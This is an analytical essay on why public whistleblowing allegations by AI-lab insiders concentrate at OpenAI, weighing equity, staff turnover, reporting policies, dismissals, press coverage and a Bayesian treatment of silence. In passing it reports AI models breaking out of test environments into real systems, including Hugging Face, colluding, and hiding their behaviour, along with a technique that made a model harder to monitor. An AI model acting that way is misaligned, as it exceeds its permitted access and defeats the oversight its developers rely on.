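Research on accounting fraud provides evidence that equity discourages whistleblowing. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines whether companies that misstated their finances gave ordinary employees more stock options. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it loses value if news of a fraud lowers the share price.

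They used shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2011 to identify companies accused of misreporting. According to AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School* (2016), the sample had 784 cases at 663 companies, covering 1,243 years of alleged violations. They compared these companies with every company in a standard database of executive pay that had no alleged violation.

Companies accused of misreporting granted 14% more stock options during the alleged misreporting than companies that nobody had accused, and their grants fell by 32% once it stopped (Morris 2017, *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud*). Among the accused companies, those that no whistleblower had exposed granted 78% more options than those exposed by a whistleblower.

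Whistleblowers had exposed only about a tenth of the accused companies, so the 78% figure depends on roughly 66 companies. The sample also leaves out any company that was never caught. Young, fast-growing companies tend to grant many options and may have few whistleblowers for other reasons. Richard Sloan, an accounting professor, called the evidence "largely circumstantial" in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, and argued that further research had to rule out other explanations.

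The finding may not apply to AI safety. An accusation of fraud casts doubt on the profits that support the share price, whereas investors may not care about a skipped safety test. Nolan notes that Anthropic itself told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An Anthropic employee who issues the same warning tells shareholders nothing new. An allegation that the company had misled the public about its tests could reduce the value of employees' shares much more, so equity might discourage allegations while hardly affecting warnings.

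Money alone does not explain who spoke, because if it did, Google and Meta should have had the most accusers. Their staff can sell vested shares on the open market, and one safety complaint is unlikely to move the share price of such a large company much. The first big group of accusers came from OpenAI, even though the company's exit papers meant its staff had far more to lose in early 2024.

A better version of the argument is about savings. OpenAI had let employees sell shares in several company-run sales by early 2024, while Anthropic held its first in 2025, according to press reports. Someone leaving OpenAI in 2024 was therefore more likely than someone leaving Anthropic to have enough cash to go without a salary for a while. That might help explain why insiders have made more public allegations at OpenAI than at Anthropic, but it doesn't explain the difference between OpenAI and Google,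 where employees had been able to sell shares for years.

Some of the best-known critics spoke at a financial cost. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested and told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held OpenAI equity, which gave him a reason to spare that company, but he criticised it in the same posts.

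### Who leaves each company

People who have left no longer risk dismissal, so a company that loses more staff should have more potential accusers. The venture capital firm SignalFire measured how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical workers, has newer figures for researchers and engineers, which Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Neither article gives figures for xAI.

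| Measure | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still employed after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | 67% | 78% | 80% | 64% |
| Hires per departure (Zeki) | 5.7 in 2025 | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 22 in 2025 | 3 in 2025 |
| Annual growth in researchers and engineers since 2022 (Zeki) | 97% | 27% | 152% | |

According to SignalFire, OpenAI lost 33% of these recruits within two years, compared with 22% at DeepMind and 20% at Anthropic. OpenAI's higher rate is consistent with the explanation, but these differences are small compared with the differences in the number of named accusers. Meta lost a larger share than OpenAI, but only one of its well-known accusers complained about a frontier model.

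Zeki's ratios are harder to interpret because a company that hires quickly will have a high ratio even if many people leave. Combining them with the growth rates gives a rough estimate of departures. If OpenAI grew by 97% in a year and made 5.7 hires for each person who left, about 21% of its starting staff left that year (0.97 ÷ (5.7 − 1)). The same calculation for Anthropic gives about 7% (1.52 ÷ (22 − 1)). The estimates mix 2025 ratios with average growth since 2022, but they suggest that OpenAI was losing researchers at about three times Anthropic's rate. That could account for a substantial part of the gap between the two companies, though not for a ratio of fourteen accusers to one.

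DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023. The ratio was near 2 when its recent accusers, Alex Turner, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, went public between July and October 2026. Current and former staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of better offers, shares in companies about to list, low morale and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. Most of these departures were probably unrelated to safety, but they left more people free to talk.

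Where people go after leaving may also matter. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. A new employer in the industry may not welcome a public quarrel with a rival, and readers may suspect the critic of helping the new employer. Anthropic loses few people to its competitors, so relatively few could criticise it while working at another frontier developer. Fortune (2025) reported that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse, and almost eleven times more likely in DeepMind's case.

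### Reporting inside the company

Insiders who trust their employer's reporting system have less reason to go public. Three-quarters of award recipients in the US securities regulator's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the problem internally, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, which cites the regulator's 2021 report.

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first of the five to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* called the policy quite general and objected that reports go through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that staff could also report to a board member or an outside party.

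AIWI grades companies on how much they disclose about their reporting systems, not how well those systems work. All five companies say they have a policy, which meets the lowest level. Only OpenAI has reached Level 1, which it did by publishing its policy. None has reached Level 2, which requires evidence of results, such as how many reports the company received and what happened to the people who made them.

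Anthropic has since published a narrower policy, which covers reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and still linked to this reporting policy in December 2026. AIWI points out that it is not a complete whistleblowing policy because other legal violations and misconduct fall under policies that Anthropic had not published.

The table combines these disclosures with the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey. Meta did not answer the survey. A dash means no answer is available.

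| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | General policy, since October 2024 | Code of conduct only (2025) | Breaches of its scaling policy only (December 2026) | Code of conduct only (2025) | None (2025) |
| Covers safety concerns that break no law or company policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | No |
| Covers misleading statements about AI capabilities | No | Yes | Yes | – | No |
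| Protects reports to outsiders | Yes, citing law enforcement agencies | Yes | Yes | – | Only to a regulator |
| Deadlines for handling a report | None | Yes, with a right to escalate | – | – | None |

Google DeepMind described Google's code of conduct as a public whistleblowing policy, but the Future of Life Institute disagreed. The institute also found that Meta's code refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" that the public cannot access.

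On paper, Google offered its staff better terms than OpenAI did. If its whistleblowing system worked as described, some DeepMind complaints may have stayed internal because managers dealt with them. But AIWI reports that an evaluation of more than 70 companies' systems in the Netherlands put Google in the bottom three. Turner also tried to raise his concerns inside Google, though not through a formal whistleblowing channel, and went public after that failed.

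OpenAI's policy did not stop the allegations. Nine of the company's fourteen named accusers spoke after the month the policy appeared. Even a good policy might not have stopped them, because a hotline is more useful for reporting a hidden breach than for opposing the chief executive's strategy. Several of the accusers objected to decisions that OpenAI's leaders had made openly, such as advertising and military work.

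Employees may also distrust their company's reporting procedures. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that many did not know about or understand these procedures. One expected that using them would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." Another said managers automatically learned when someone took the whistleblowing training. AIWI does not say how many people gave such answers or where they worked, so the interviews cannot show that fear was greater at one company than another.

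### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked METR, the outside evaluator, for an independent audit of that incident, and Korbak was its technical contact. METR published its report in late August.

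The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1. OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A week later, the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, and each posted their own account of events on X.

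Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues added that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies as the work went on.

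Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. The executive had given her access for recruiting, and the letter says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. The department did not, and the executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She opened a sensitive message of the executive's by accident, told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access.

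Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, so that people can still check what a model is doing, for instance by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported.

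The three also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on September 1 about a technique that made OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard rumours about a memo shared at board level, but OpenAI had never raised it with them.

OpenAI responded on October 9 that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not describe the violations or link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

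Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Wang admits opening an email that was not meant for her, and if the rules were still taking shape, as Korbak claims, he and OpenAI could honestly disagree about whether he broke them. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish details about former employees, but outsiders cannot check its claim of a pattern without those details. The researchers gave specific accounts that OpenAI could contradict, which counts somewhat in their favour.

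### Whether OpenAI tolerated more dissent

The three researchers wrote that open disagreement had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI" until the week they were fired. If so, the public may have heard more criticism from OpenAI's staff because they were already used to arguing with their managers, which may have made it easier to criticise the company publicly.

Joshua Achiam's case supports this view, since he kept his job after publicly questioning OpenAI's subpoenas. Research on ordinary companies also suggests that frequent complaints can be a healthy sign. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies, which found that companies with more reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. But nobody has shown that the same is true of public reports.

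The letter is weaker evidence about 2024, when the allegations were most concentrated. Wang, who had interned at OpenAI in 2019, returned in 2025, and Korbak and Balesni joined at about the same time, so none of the three saw the earlier disputes from inside. The authors also wanted OpenAI to restore an open culture, which gave them a reason to describe the old one generously. In 2024 the company was still using exit papers that banned criticism, and all four current employees who signed that June's open letter did so anonymously.

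Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI had also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Of these five researchers, only Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team, has made no well-known allegation. The other four are more than a quarter of OpenAI's fourteen named accusers. Firing people removes the main penalty for speaking and gives them a reputation to defend, so OpenAI's attempts to control information probably led to more allegations against it.

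Other companies have also disciplined staff. Google fired about 50 workers in April 2024, by the protesters' count, after sit-ins against its contract with Israel. Meta said in February 2025 that it had fired roughly 20 people for leaking. xAI told Benjamin De Kraker to delete a post or lose his job. There is no well-known case of Anthropic dismissing a researcher over leaks or criticism. OpenAI therefore doesn't stand out for how many people it punished, but several of them were safety researchers who complained about safety, and journalists were keen to quote them.

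Google DeepMind also restricted what its researchers could publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI. Nolan, summarizing that report, wrote that researchers found it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in DeepMind's products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research. Such rules could keep technical criticism from the public even if no one threatened the critics.

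Hostility sometimes extends to people who try to help whistleblowers. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, told Transformer that one AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for public whistleblowing policies. He would not name the company, so the incident cannot be attributed to any of the five.

### Whether OpenAI stories get more attention

ChatGPT made OpenAI the best-known company that works mainly on AI. An editor choosing between two similar complaints might prefer the one about a product that readers use. Reporters who covered the 2023 board crisis also met many OpenAI employees, who could contact them later. Nobody appears to have published a count of press coverage that would show whether an allegation against OpenAI gets more attention than a similar one against a rival.

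Resignations over military contracts allow a rough comparison between OpenAI and DeepMind. One of the best-known cases is Caitlin Kalinowski, who left OpenAI over its Pentagon agreement in March 2026. Turner, Kirsch and Liguori left DeepMind over similar work and became less well known, even though Turner published a long account and the BBC interviewed the other two. However, Kalinowski was more senior and resigned while Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was at its height, so OpenAI's fame may not explain the difference.

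The less prominent cases also come disproportionately from other companies. OpenAI accounts for fourteen of the fifteen well-known named accusers but only two of the six less prominent people who clearly belong on the list (Todor Markov and Rosie Campbell). Selective press coverage therefore seems to exaggerate OpenAI's lead, but it does not create it, since OpenAI still accounts for sixteen of all twenty-one people.

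Fame cannot fully explain the concentration of allegations at OpenAI, because Google and Meta are at least as famous. Timnit Gebru's dismissal from Google and Frances Haugen's leak from Facebook were international news before ChatGPT existed. Journalists have also pursued xAI's insiders, many of whom spoke anonymously, so a lack of media interest does not explain why xAI has few named accusers.

By September 2026, an insider could reach a huge audience without having worked at OpenAI. Coxon did so when he left Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, which is easier to understand and share than a complaint about a testing schedule. Dramatic warnings may therefore attract more public attention than detailed allegations, whichever company they come from.

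### What would count against this view

The best test would compare internal complaints with public ones. If the companies published the figures AIWI asks for, outsiders could see whether staff at DeepMind and Anthropic had raised as many serious concerns per employee as staff at OpenAI. If they had, but OpenAI's staff had gone public more often, that would strongly support this view. If OpenAI's staff had also complained far more internally, obstacles to going public or being heard could not explain the pattern, though fear might still have kept staff at the other companies from complaining even internally.

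Anthropic's stock market listing will provide another test. Employees of newly listed companies usually have to wait several months before they can sell their shares. After that, Anthropic's staff will be much freer to cash out and leave. If financial risk kept them quiet, allegations should become more common, although shareholder disputes could also cause a rise. Continued silence would count against the financial part of the argument.

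The tolerance argument predicts fewer allegations from current OpenAI staff if the October dismissals made them afraid. A further rise would suggest that anger matters more than permission. To test the role of the press, a researcher could collect every public statement by insiders at the five companies, including those no journalist covered, and see whether OpenAI's share falls. If it stayed about the same, media attention would have had little to do with the pattern.

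## Where the explanations disagree and what the evidence shows

All five explanations predict that OpenAI would have many public accusers, so the number of accusers there is not evidence for one explanation over another. The explanations differ on when insiders would speak out, which companies would be exceptions, what people would say after changing employers, and why allegations spread in 2026.

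| Explanation | When allegations should rise | xAI and Anthropic before 2026 | People who work at two companies | The spread in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse conduct | After safety failures and broken promises | Many at xAI, few at Anthropic | Accuse the worse employer | Starts where conduct gets worse |
| Safety-focused hiring | Whenever such staff lose faith in the company | Few at xAI, many at Anthropic | Complain about both | Follows rising fear of AI |
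| Exit agreements | Soon after May 2024, then fade | No clear prediction | Accuse OpenAI, mostly over its terms | None, unless other companies' terms changed |
| Governance crises | Around the board dispute, the restructuring and Musk's trial | Few at both | Accuse the employer with the public fight | Follows a fight over control |
| Selection | When insiders can afford to speak and the public is listening | Few named critics at both | Accuse a company they have left, especially a famous one | Follows departures, money and imitation |

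### Timing

Half of OpenAI's fourteen named accusers spoke in just three months: May and June 2024, and October 2026.

Supporters of the conduct, exit-agreement and governance explanations can all cite the events of May 2024, which happened too close together for their dates to separate the causes. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13 after one week of tests for catastrophic risks, and Ilya Sutskever's departure became public the next day. Jan Leike's posts and Kelsey Piper's first story about the exit agreements both appeared on May 17. Within a week, OpenAI announced that it would release former staff from those agreements.

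If the release from contracts had been the main cause, allegations should have peaked in the summer of 2024 and then faded. They fell to two in the second half of 2024 and one in the first half of 2025, but then rose again, reaching four in late 2026. The governance explanation also fits the dates poorly. Geoffrey Irving was the only well-known former employee to accuse OpenAI's leaders in the six months after the board dispute, and none of the fourteen allegations dates from Musk's trial in April and May 2026.

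Safety failures don't explain the timing of the allegations well either. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Gonzales's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (2026) reports that Anthropic later found a fourth incident, dating from January, and admitted that it had been too confident in saying the models believed their targets were simulated.

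If failures of this kind produced allegations, insiders at both companies should have made some about the break-ins. OpenAI had four named accusers that October, but none complained mainly about the break-in. Anthropic's first well-known accuser, Shaya Zarkesh, came forward in November and gave other examples. Perhaps insiders had little to add because both companies had disclosed what their models did.

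Both peaks in allegations at OpenAI followed company actions that affected its safety staff. In 2024, OpenAI closed the Superalignment team and was still pressing departing employees to sign away their right to criticise it. In 2026, it fired three safety researchers. This pattern supports the conduct explanation if "conduct" includes how a company treats its staff, but counts against it if "conduct" means only how dangerous the models are or how well the company tests them. The evidence also counts against exit agreements as an explanation for any allegations after 2024.

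Records of when each complaint first reached a manager would help to show whether OpenAI's treatment of its staff created the complaints or whether the closures and dismissals only made old ones public. Most complaints would have been new when they became public in the first case, and already a year old in the second.

### The exceptions: xAI and Anthropic

xAI had very few safety staff, yet it had almost as many anonymous cases as OpenAI in the year to February 2026, five against six in the AI Whistleblower Initiative's summary. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company needs safety-focused employees before anyone will complain.

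Whom a company hires seems to affect what insiders complain about more than whether they complain. The initiative notes that xAI sent no reports in 2024 to the US centre that collects companies' reports of child abuse imagery, and that xAI did not act when its own safety team raised concerns about such material. Employees can object to that whatever they believe about advanced AI, but Leike's complaint about a shortage of chips for research on controlling future systems matters only to someone who expects those systems to be dangerous.

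The xAI case supports the conduct explanation. The selection explanation can account for why xAI's critics withheld their names, since many were annotation workers with less money and fewer job offers than a senior researcher. Checking this would require knowing the anonymous sources' jobs and savings, which only the journalists could find out and have good reason to protect.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had no well-known named accuser until November 2026, although it had the kind of staff who could have made a wave of allegations. For most of that time, the simplest explanation is that its staff had less to object to or trusted their leaders more. That explanation is weaker for the months after February 24, 2026, when the company dropped its commitment to pause.

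In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner recalls reading on February 25 that the Pentagon had given Anthropic until Friday to remove its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Being threatened by the government for keeping that promise may have helped deter people at Anthropic from publicly accusing the company of abandoning a different one that week. Turner, who worked for a competitor, concluded that at Anthropic "ethics won".

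This indirectly supports the governance explanation, because a fight with an outsider can unite a company just as a fight between its leaders can divide it. But the standoff cannot explain why Anthropic's staff were silent before 2026. Internal messages from the week of the policy change would show whether staff objected privately and kept quiet out of loyalty, or mostly agreed with the decision.

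The two exceptions suggest that allegations like those at OpenAI require both employees who joined because of a company's promises and a company that broke them. By 2024 OpenAI had many such employees and had not given one team its promised computing power. xAI met neither condition, and its insiders complained about visible harm instead. Anthropic had such employees, but before 2026 it had not broken a promise as clearly as OpenAI had. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI weapons, removed the ban in 2025 and signed its Pentagon contract in April 2026. The first named accuser of 2026 at its DeepMind unit came forward three months after the contract was signed.

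People who rely on a company's promises don't have to be safety specialists. Sofia Liguori, for example, joined Google DeepMind to work on electricity grids. But the hiring explanation is harder to test if it covers anyone who took a company's promises seriously, and it becomes circular if the only evidence that they did is that they complained. A survey asking new employees at all five companies what they expect, repeated when they leave, would avoid this problem.

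### People who worked at more than one company

People keep their temperament and their views about AI when they change jobs, so if someone accuses one employer and not another, the difference probably comes from the companies or from the circumstances in which the person left each one. Comparing two groups of employees is weaker evidence, because one group might contain more people who are inclined to object.

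| Person | Employers, in order | About OpenAI | About the other company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | Safety had lost out to products, and his team lacked computing power | No well-known criticism of either |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Sam Altman had lied to him | No well-known criticism |
| John Schulman | OpenAI, Anthropic | He was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research | No well-known criticism |
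| William Saunders and Todor Markov | OpenAI, Anthropic | Both made allegations after leaving | No well-known criticism |
| Jacob Coxon | OpenAI, Anthropic | Staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" | Staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" |
| Tomek Korbak | Anthropic, OpenAI | Praised its open culture, but objected to his dismissal and its effect on colleagues | No well-known criticism |
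| Caitlin Kalinowski | Meta, OpenAI | Resigned over its Pentagon agreement | No well-known criticism |

Coxon is the most useful case because he compared two employers directly. The remarks in the table come from his resignation thread, as Nolan reported it. In a WIRED interview reported by Gonzales, he also called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, although he still owned OpenAI equity.

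His comparison still has limits. He spent only four months at Anthropic, compared with most of three years at OpenAI, so he had less time to see a promise broken. He also chose to leave OpenAI for Anthropic, and people who change jobs by choice usually expect the new employer to be better. He did not work on safety at either company, so he may have known little about the tests that insiders at OpenAI complained about.

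Korbak went in the other direction, so his case does not depend on a preference for Anthropic. He and two colleagues wrote in a letter that staff could raise concerns and disagree openly, which was "part of what made OpenAI special", and that the norms seemed to be shifting (Korbak and colleagues). By that account, OpenAI got worse at a particular moment, which fits the evidence on timing and counts against the idea that it had always treated dissent badly.

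Leike, Irving, Korbak and Kalinowski have each left OpenAI and at least one other company in the table, and each accused only OpenAI. Nobody in the table did the reverse. If each had been equally likely to accuse either employer, the chance of all four accusing OpenAI would be one in sixteen, or about 6%.

Most of the people in the table are there only because they are known for criticising OpenAI, so that calculation overstates the support for the conduct explanation. Researchers who moved between Google and Meta and said nothing about either would never be included. A complete list might look different. Schulman, for example, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic less than three months after Leike and said nearly the opposite about support for safety work.

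Other circumstances changed along with the employer. Leike led a team at OpenAI but had been a more junior researcher at DeepMind, years before anyone had built a model like GPT-4. Saunders and Markov still worked at Anthropic in July 2026, so they could have lost their jobs for criticising it. Some of these people may also have signed stricter agreements with one company than with the other.

These cases weaken the simplest form of the hiring explanation, since people who complain by temperament should have complained everywhere they worked. The cases support the conduct explanation only slightly. For a better test, a researcher could list everyone who has worked at two or more of the five companies, including those who never spoke publicly, and ask them the same confidential questions about each employer. Companies that track job moves already have much of the data for such a list.

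### Why allegations spread in 2026

The order of events rules out some causes of the spread to Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

| 2026 | Events | Insiders at Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| January–February | The Pentagon threatens Anthropic, which drops its commitment to pause | Turner begins his campaign at Google; Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic |
| April | Google signs its Pentagon contract; an Anthropic model escapes a test environment | More than 600 Google employees sign a letter against the contract |
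| May–June | Anthropic files confidentially for a share listing | DeepMind staff seek a union; a Google director resigns |
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that models broke into real systems | Turner publishes his account |
| August | Anthropic finds its fourth incident | Josh Engels leaves DeepMind; Joe Benton leaves Anthropic |
| September | Coxon's resignation on the 8th reaches more than 100 million people | Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks back parts of it; Engels posts his reasons |
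| October | OpenAI's dismissals become public | Andreas Kirsch and Liguori leave DeepMind |
| November | Anthropic lists its shares | Zarkesh publishes his letter |

**Military contracts** were the main cause of the allegations at Google DeepMind. Turner first objected in January to Google's sales of cloud services to US immigration agencies, after federal agents had killed two people. About 250 colleagues then signed his petition asking Jeff Dean to oppose a Pentagon deal. Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026) identifies the director who resigned as René Mayrhofer, head of Android platform security. Mayrhofer called his departure "unavoidable" after the deal.

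Google staff had tried to change the company from inside before anyone went public. In 2018 a petition with thousands of signatures and several resignations forced Google to abandon Project Maven, an earlier military contract, but employees have since lost much of that influence (Fortune, 2026). By May 2026 the people behind the union bid were considering "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini. This fits well with Albert Hirschman's argument about exit and voice, that people leave when complaining inside stops working. Dean also left in August, though Turner says no public information connects his departure with the later contract.

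The contracts also explain some of the differences between companies. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and xAI accepted terms similar to Google's, and Anthropic refused them. Insiders at Google and OpenAI made allegations about military work, while Anthropic's one named accuser complained about other things. xAI is an exception because no well-known insider there objected, but it had made no comparable promise about weapons. The allegations about military work fit explanations based on company conduct, on broken promises and on staff who cared about those promises.

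Another change at DeepMind had less effect. In August Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division, which raised fears about the team's independence (Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*). Kirsch and Liguori resigned within about two months, but both objected mainly to military work. This is slight evidence against the view that weakening safety teams is enough to prompt public allegations.

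**Model incidents and more capable models** explain warnings much better than they explain allegations. Engels worked on DeepMind's safety team for advanced AI and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI before joining METR. According to 王, he left DeepMind partly because of incidents in which AI systems had colluded, broken into companies and hidden their behaviour. The severity of any single incident worried him less than what the incidents implied about systems that act increasingly on their own.

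Hubinger made a similar distinction at Anthropic. He wrote that the risk from present models was low but that he feared superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, which was "happening faster than we thought" (quoted in Queally, 2026). Insiders at all the companies could have the same fear, whatever their employer had done. This supports the hiring explanation for warnings, because people who already worried about such systems were most likely to see the incidents as an early sign of them. But the incidents cannot be the whole cause, because Sharma left Anthropic in February, months before either company disclosed its summer break-ins.

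Anthropic's planned share listing gave its staff a reason to delay speaking out, since a public quarrel could have lowered the value of their equity. It also made anything they said more newsworthy. Many people took Hubinger's comment as either a public relations blunder or deliberate "fear marketing" before the listing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The marketing theory doesn't fit Coxon well, because he had given up his chance of Anthropic shares.

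Zarkesh published his letter in the month of the listing, but he had left about three months earlier, and his complaints were about decisions made before the listing. Staff of newly listed companies usually cannot sell their shares immediately, so the listing had probably not yet given many people the money to speak freely. The listing also cannot explain anything at Google, whose shares have traded publicly since 2004.

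Imitation could explain when people spoke, even if it doesn't explain why they left their companies. Coxon urged other researchers to call for different conditions, and several people spoke within a week. The attention Coxon's posts received may have persuaded Engels to explain himself in public. But Engels had left DeepMind three weeks before he posted, which puts his departure in August, and Benton left Anthropic in late August, so neither can have resigned because of Coxon's posts.

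The size of Coxon's audience is also poor evidence that his message was more serious than earlier ones. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared more than 100 million views for Coxon with 6.1 million for Leike's posts in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's letter in its first two days. Lichtenberg suggested that public anger about data centres had prepared people to listen. He also described an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whether or not it is true.

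Leike made an allegation, while Coxon issued a warning, a difference Lichtenberg overlooked in calling their posts "nearly identical." By September, mostly warnings had spread to Anthropic, but readers who treat the two posts as the same will conclude that allegations had.

Imitation also does not explain the named allegations well. Turner published his two months before Coxon resigned. Kirsch and Liguori made theirs after Coxon, but they objected to contracts they had known about since April. OpenAI's three dismissed researchers had not chosen to leave. The evidence therefore supports the selection explanation much more for why warnings reached so many people in 2026 than for who accused their company.

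The dates people gave notice and what they said in exit interviews would distinguish these causes better than their public posts can. A rise in resignations at Google DeepMind in May, before the July incidents, would point to the contract. A rise at both Anthropic and DeepMind in August would make the incidents the more likely cause, and a rise at both only after September 8 would make imitation a much more convincing explanation.

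## Whether silence at other companies is evidence of better conduct

Silence from a company's insiders is evidence of good conduct only to the extent that misconduct would have led someone to speak out. That depends mostly on how many employees would know about the misconduct and how likely each would be to go public.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. For a company without public accusers, the rule is:

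odds of good conduct after the silence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of silence if the company is well run, divided by the probability of silence if it is hiding misconduct. A ratio of 1 means the silence does not change the odds that the company is well run.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose thirty employees would know about any serious misconduct, and each would make a public allegation with probability p, whatever the others did. The probability that all thirty stay silent is (1 − p)³⁰, which is about 21% if p is 5% and 86% if p is 0.5%. Even at a well-run company, an employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge, so suppose such a company has a 90% chance of facing no allegations.

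If p is 5%, the likelihood ratio is 4.2 (0.9 ÷ 0.2146), and silence should raise someone's confidence that the company was well run from 50% to about 81%. If p is 0.5%, the ratio is 1.05, and confidence should rise only to 51%. Outsiders rarely know which value is closer to the truth, so they rarely know whether silence is fairly good evidence or almost none.

The result also depends on the starting belief. Even with p at 5%, a sceptic who gave the company a 20% chance of being well run would raise that estimate only to 51%.

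The number of people who know about misconduct also affects whether anyone speaks up. Dozens of employees might notice a skipped safety test, but perhaps only five would know that a chief executive had misled the board. If each of those five independently had a 5% chance of speaking up, there would be a 77% chance that all of them stayed silent.

### Why employees do not decide independently

The formula assumes that each employee's chance of revealing the truth is independent of their colleagues' chances. In practice, colleagues share contracts, managers and friends, and any of these can keep many people quiet at once.

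OpenAI's old exit agreement is the clearest example of how silence can mislead. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out that because signers could not mention the agreement, outsiders could easily take their silence to mean they had no important criticisms. If hundreds of people stay quiet for the same reason, their silence is more like one piece of evidence than hundreds of independent ones.

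Informal pressure can have the same effect without a contract. The former OpenAI employee at METR who commented on that post listed some forms it can take, such as a company losing interest in doing research with a critic or making life harder for the critic's colleagues.

Suppose instead, in the invented example, that at half of all companies with misconduct the climate is so hostile that nobody speaks, and at the other half each employee speaks with probability 10%. The average is still 5%, but the chance of complete silence rises from 0.21 to 0.52. If all thirty employees either speak together or not at all, still with a 5% chance of speaking, it rises to 0.95.

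| Assumption | Chance of silence despite misconduct | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in good conduct, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty know, each speaks with probability 5% | 0.21 | 4.2 | 81% |
| Thirty know, each speaks with probability 0.5% | 0.86 | 1.05 | 51% |
| Five know, each speaks with probability 5% | 0.77 | 1.2 | 54% |
| Thirty know, but nobody speaks at half of such companies | 0.52 | 1.7 | 63% |
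| Thirty know and act as one, speaking with probability 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 49% |

The last row falls below 50% because, in the example, a well-run company has a 10% chance of an allegation and a badly run one has only a 5% chance. In reality, whatever discourages true allegations would probably discourage mistaken ones too, so the ratio would be close to 1.

People also influence each other to speak up. Welch and Stubben (2020), in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, asked whether harassment claims rose during the #MeToo movement of 2017 because of more harassment or greater willingness to report it. A burst of allegations, like a long silence, can therefore be weaker evidence about conduct than the number of people involved suggests.

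### The same reasoning applied to OpenAI

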